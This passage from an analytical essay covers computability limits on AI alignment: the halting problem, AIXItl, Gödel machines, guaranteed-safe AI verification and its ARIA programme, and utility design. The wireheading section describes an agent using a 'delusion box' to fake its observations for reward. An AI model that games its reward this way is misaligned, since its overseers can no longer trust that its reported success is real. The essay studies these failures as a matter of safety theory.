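For example, if p₇ returns 12 when given 7, then d(7) = 13. We can compute d(n) for any n by finding pₙ, running it on n and adding 1. This procedure ends because pₙ halts. But if some program pₖ in the language computed d, then pₖ(k) would equal pₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible.

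Adding d to the language doesn't help, because the proof applies to the larger language too. The proof also shows that the language can't contain its own interpreter, because an interpreter and addition would be enough to define d. An agent confined to such a language therefore can't simulate every program in that language, which matters if its world contains agents built the same way.

For most other purposes the loss is small. If we can calculate a limit on a program's running time in advance using only "repeat" loops, we can rewrite the program as a loop that repeats that many times. Such loops can calculate enormous limits, such as 2^(2^n), so the functions this language leaves out would take far too long to compute anyway.

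### Does halting make safety decidable?

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues ask whether a program can determine that an AI system's outputs will always be acceptable. They assume a computable "judge" function J(i, o), which returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. By Rice's theorem, no program can answer their question for every system. They argue that the question is decidable for systems that are guaranteed to halt.

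Guaranteeing that a program halts isn't enough, because Rice's result also holds for programs that return an answer on every input. For example, we can write a program that takes a number n, runs some program T for n steps, and prints "harmful" if T has halted by then and "harmless" otherwise. This program always halts, and we can even write it in the language of "repeat" loops, but it prints "harmless" on every input exactly when T never halts.

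The argument works because Melo and colleagues also fix the size of the input. A neural network that receives L bits has 2^L possible inputs, and if it always halts, a program can check its output on each of them. An input of 1,000 bits requires more than 10^301 checks. An agent that receives new input in every round also needs a limit on the number of rounds. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that eventually forces the system into a final state. With 100 rounds of 1,000 bits each, there are 2^100,000 possible input sequences. They accept that checking may remain impractical, and describe decidability as a starting point rather than a solution to alignment.

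Melo and colleagues also propose a method that takes less computation, in which J checks each output as the system produces it. If J rejects the output, the system returns a harmless substitute that J accepts. This needs only one call to J per output, however many inputs are possible. But whether a motor command or a piece of advice is acceptable usually depends on its effects, so J has to predict them. In those cases, the filter makes outputs safe only if J already contains a good enough version of eval. Melo and colleagues leave the definition of J open and call it the main practical difficulty. Because J checks one output at a time, it could also approve a series of outputs that together do harm.

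They also suggest a utility function with a cost for time,

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) eventually exceeds every possible reward. This gives the agent a reason to stop, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will. An agent that misjudges its options, or whose planning procedure never finishes, can run past the point where stopping was best. The counter doesn't have this weakness, because it works whatever the agent prefers.

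Melo and colleagues conclude that designers should build systems from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This method can produce infinitely many acceptable systems, but not all of them. If a program could list exactly the programs that always halt with acceptable outputs, we could confirm that T never halts by waiting for its "harmless" program to appear on the list.

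### Acting only on what it can prove

A designer can also let the agent consider any program but require a proof before the agent relies on it. Hutter's AIXItl, a time-bounded version of AIXI, works this way. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI itself is uncomputable. AIXItl considers only policies whose code is at most l bits long and that take at most t steps to choose an action. With each action, a policy must also output an estimate of future reward.

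1. Before it acts, AIXItl goes through all possible proofs of up to a certain length. It keeps a policy if it finds a proof that the policy never claims more than its true expected reward.
2. In each round, it runs all the policies it has kept and takes the action of the one with the highest claim.

AIXItl therefore never has to compute a policy's true value, because it uses a lower bound that the policy supplies and the proof guarantees. If rewards can't be negative, a policy that always claims a value of 0 is certain to pass. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) notes that AIXItl needs this assumption about rewards, although AIXI doesn't.

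According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, if proofs may be up to m bits long, the preparation takes time proportional to m² × 2^m, and each round then takes time proportional to 2^l × t. If l is 100 and each policy takes a millisecond, running all the possible policies once would take about 4 × 10^19 years. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter says the ideal agent would need only t steps itself and be at least as intelligent as any other program with that limit. But he thinks such an agent may not exist, and that we can realistically hope for one that is slower by a constant factor of 2^l.

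Requiring a proof also excludes good policies. A neural network may play Go very well, but if no short proof shows that its estimates are never too high, AIXItl will select a mediocre policy that has such a proof.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies the same idea to changes in the agent's own code. *Gödel Machines* describes an initial program that contains axioms about the hardware, the program itself and the utility function. Part of the program searches for a proof that a rewrite of the code is useful, and the machine carries out the rewrite when it finds one. The rewrite can replace any part of the code, including the proof search.

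The proof must show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for other rewrites. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because the machine can't make a small improvement if its axioms imply that waiting for a larger one is better. But the machine isn't guaranteed to find a proof soon, or at all.

Incompleteness permanently prevents a Gödel machine from making some useful rewrites. Suppose the machine spends every tenth step checking whether program T has halted, because it would lose everything if T halted undetected. If T never halts, removing the check would be an improvement. Let T be the earlier 748-state machine. If set theory is consistent, T never halts, but a Gödel machine that relies only on the axioms of set theory can't prove that T never halts, so it will keep checking forever.

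Replacing the proof searcher raises a related problem. The machine could justify relying on every rewrite that a new searcher will approve if it could assume that whatever its axioms prove is true. But if its axioms are consistent, they can't prove even their own consistency. The machine can still make any change whose benefit it can prove without that assumption.

In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber claims that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans won't find one either. That is true only if humans also insist on proof. Engineers regularly adopt changes because they worked in tests, and some of these are improvements nobody could have proved in advance.

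### Guaranteed safe AI

Proofs about an agent's code say little about its effects unless the axioms also describe the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of designs with three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
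- **A verifier** shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The specification corresponds to U, although it only has to separate acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones or give outcomes bounded scores. Dalrymple and colleagues require a bound so that the system can satisfy the specification completely and has no reason to optimize further. The world model corresponds to eval because it must predict the results of a given output.

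The verifier avoids Rice's theorem because it doesn't have to decide every case. It can reject any system that comes without a proof, though it may then reject some safe ones. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that finding a proof is much harder than checking it, and that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. People would then only have to understand the checker, even if an AI system had written both the program and its proof.

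But even a correct proof that a policy meets its specification is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Suppose the proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the policy should then meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 0.999 if ε is one in a million, but only 0.37 if ε is one in a thousand.

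Their most practical examples need little prediction, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that can't produce certain pathogens. In these cases, the outcome that matters is close to the machine's own output. A chatbot that never gives harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on what people do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list a range of possible human behaviours without predicting which will occur, and that the verifier could check them all. A wider range makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but fewer useful plans will pass.

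One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that an AI system could be seriously dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate models are possible. This doesn't quite follow. A system can carry out a plan by watching what happens and correcting its mistakes, which takes much less foresight than proving in advance that nothing unacceptable will happen. It also needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

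The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme, has since changed direction. Dalrymple launched the programme, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the programme's budget as £59 million and describes nine teams working on quantitative guarantees for particular uses. One team wants to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid, where operators have not adopted such methods because they lack safety guarantees.

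A separate part of the programme was meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview published that November that it had stopped selecting a team for this part, and its *Safeguarded AI* page now lists the part as cancelled. The 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* concentrates on open-source tools that let many AI agents produce formally verified work quickly, and the programme now plans to demonstrate these tools in cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI. Dalrymple, now a technical adviser to the programme, warned in January 2026 that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026).

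Software and hardware are also the easiest systems to write eval for, because engineers designed the system whose behaviour they have to predict. Success there would show that AI can produce proofs easily, but not that anyone can write a world model for a system that gives advice to millions of people.

### What should U take as its input?

Even with a good world model, the designer has to choose what the utility function evaluates. The easiest choice is the agent's history of actions and observations so far. The agent always has this history, and it is finite, so a program can evaluate any simple function of it, such as the latest reward.

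U then can't distinguish a good world from observations that make the world look good. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any it likes. Let P be the agent's probability that the box works, and suppose the highest possible reward is 1 and the agent can earn an average of 0.8 honestly. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) recounts their argument that using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P). If P is 0.9, these bounds are 0.9 and 0.82, so the agent uses the box.

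Hibbard proposes applying U to the states of a model that the agent learns from its history. The agent first finds the program q that best explains the history h, weighing how well q fits against how long it is. The utility of the history is then an average over the possible internal states z of that program:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

In Hibbard's example, the world has three bits, s, r and v, that change in a regular pattern, except that s takes the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent sees s and v but not r, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches r. It can also overwrite its observations. If it doesn't, it always knows r, because r equals the previous value of s. If it does, it can't see the errors in s as they accumulate, and its chance of matching r falls towards 1/2, so it chooses not to overwrite them.

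*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same contrast. An agent whose utility depends only on the world's inner state has no incentive to deceive itself, while one whose utility is the reward it observes has a strong incentive to do so.

Hibbard's method requires the designer to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, for example as "the variable that the agent can't observe", and the description may match nothing in the model or several things at once. An agent that has perfectly learned a deterministic world also gains nothing more from observing it. No general algorithm is known for finding the best program q. Hibbard proves that u is computable if the agent uses a finite kind of model, accepts an approximately best one, and matches descriptions to it with a procedure that always halts. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*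 (2014), uses models called finite stochastic loop programs.

The designer usually wants U to apply to the world itself. If we describe the world by the program that generates it, computing U requires determining everything of value that the program will ever do, which again raises the halting problem.

| Input of U | Is U computable? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The observed history so far | Yes, for any simple rule | False observations count as real, and unobserved events don't count |
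| States of a learned model | Yes, under Hibbard's conditions | The model may be wrong or lack what the designer cares about |
| The world itself, given as a program | Not in general | The agent never receives this input |

Hibbard's choice seems the best of the three for an agent that must calculate its utilities, but it makes U depend on the quality of the agent's predictions. An error in the model can corrupt both the agent's forecast of an outcome and its judgment of how good that outcome is.

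### Rating whole programs

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian call a program bounded-optimal if it gets the highest expected utility of any program running on a given machine in a given environment. This standard applies to the program as a whole rather than to each action. The time a program spends computing counts against it, because the environment changes in the meantime.

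Suppose a careful program takes 10 seconds to find an action worth 100, a quick one takes 1 second to find an action worth 80, and every second of delay subtracts 3. The careful program gets 70 and the quick one gets 77, so the quick one is better. On a machine ten times faster, they get 97 and 79.7, so the careful one is better.

A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs and one of them must be at least as good as the rest. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct provably bounded-optimal programs efficiently for one class of agent designs. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does as well as the best program does on the original machine.

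The agent no longer has to calculate expected utilities, but the designer has to choose its program by comparing the consequences of different programs, and needs the function U∘eval to do so. If the environment is computable and the agent's life has a deadline, the designer could in principle test every program, but there are about 10^2,408 possible programs of just one kilobyte (8,000 bits). Without a deadline, comparing two programs can depend on whether some event in the environment ever happens, and no general method can settle that for every environment. The designer does have advantages over the agent, including more time, a larger computer and the freedom to consider only programs that are easy to analyse.
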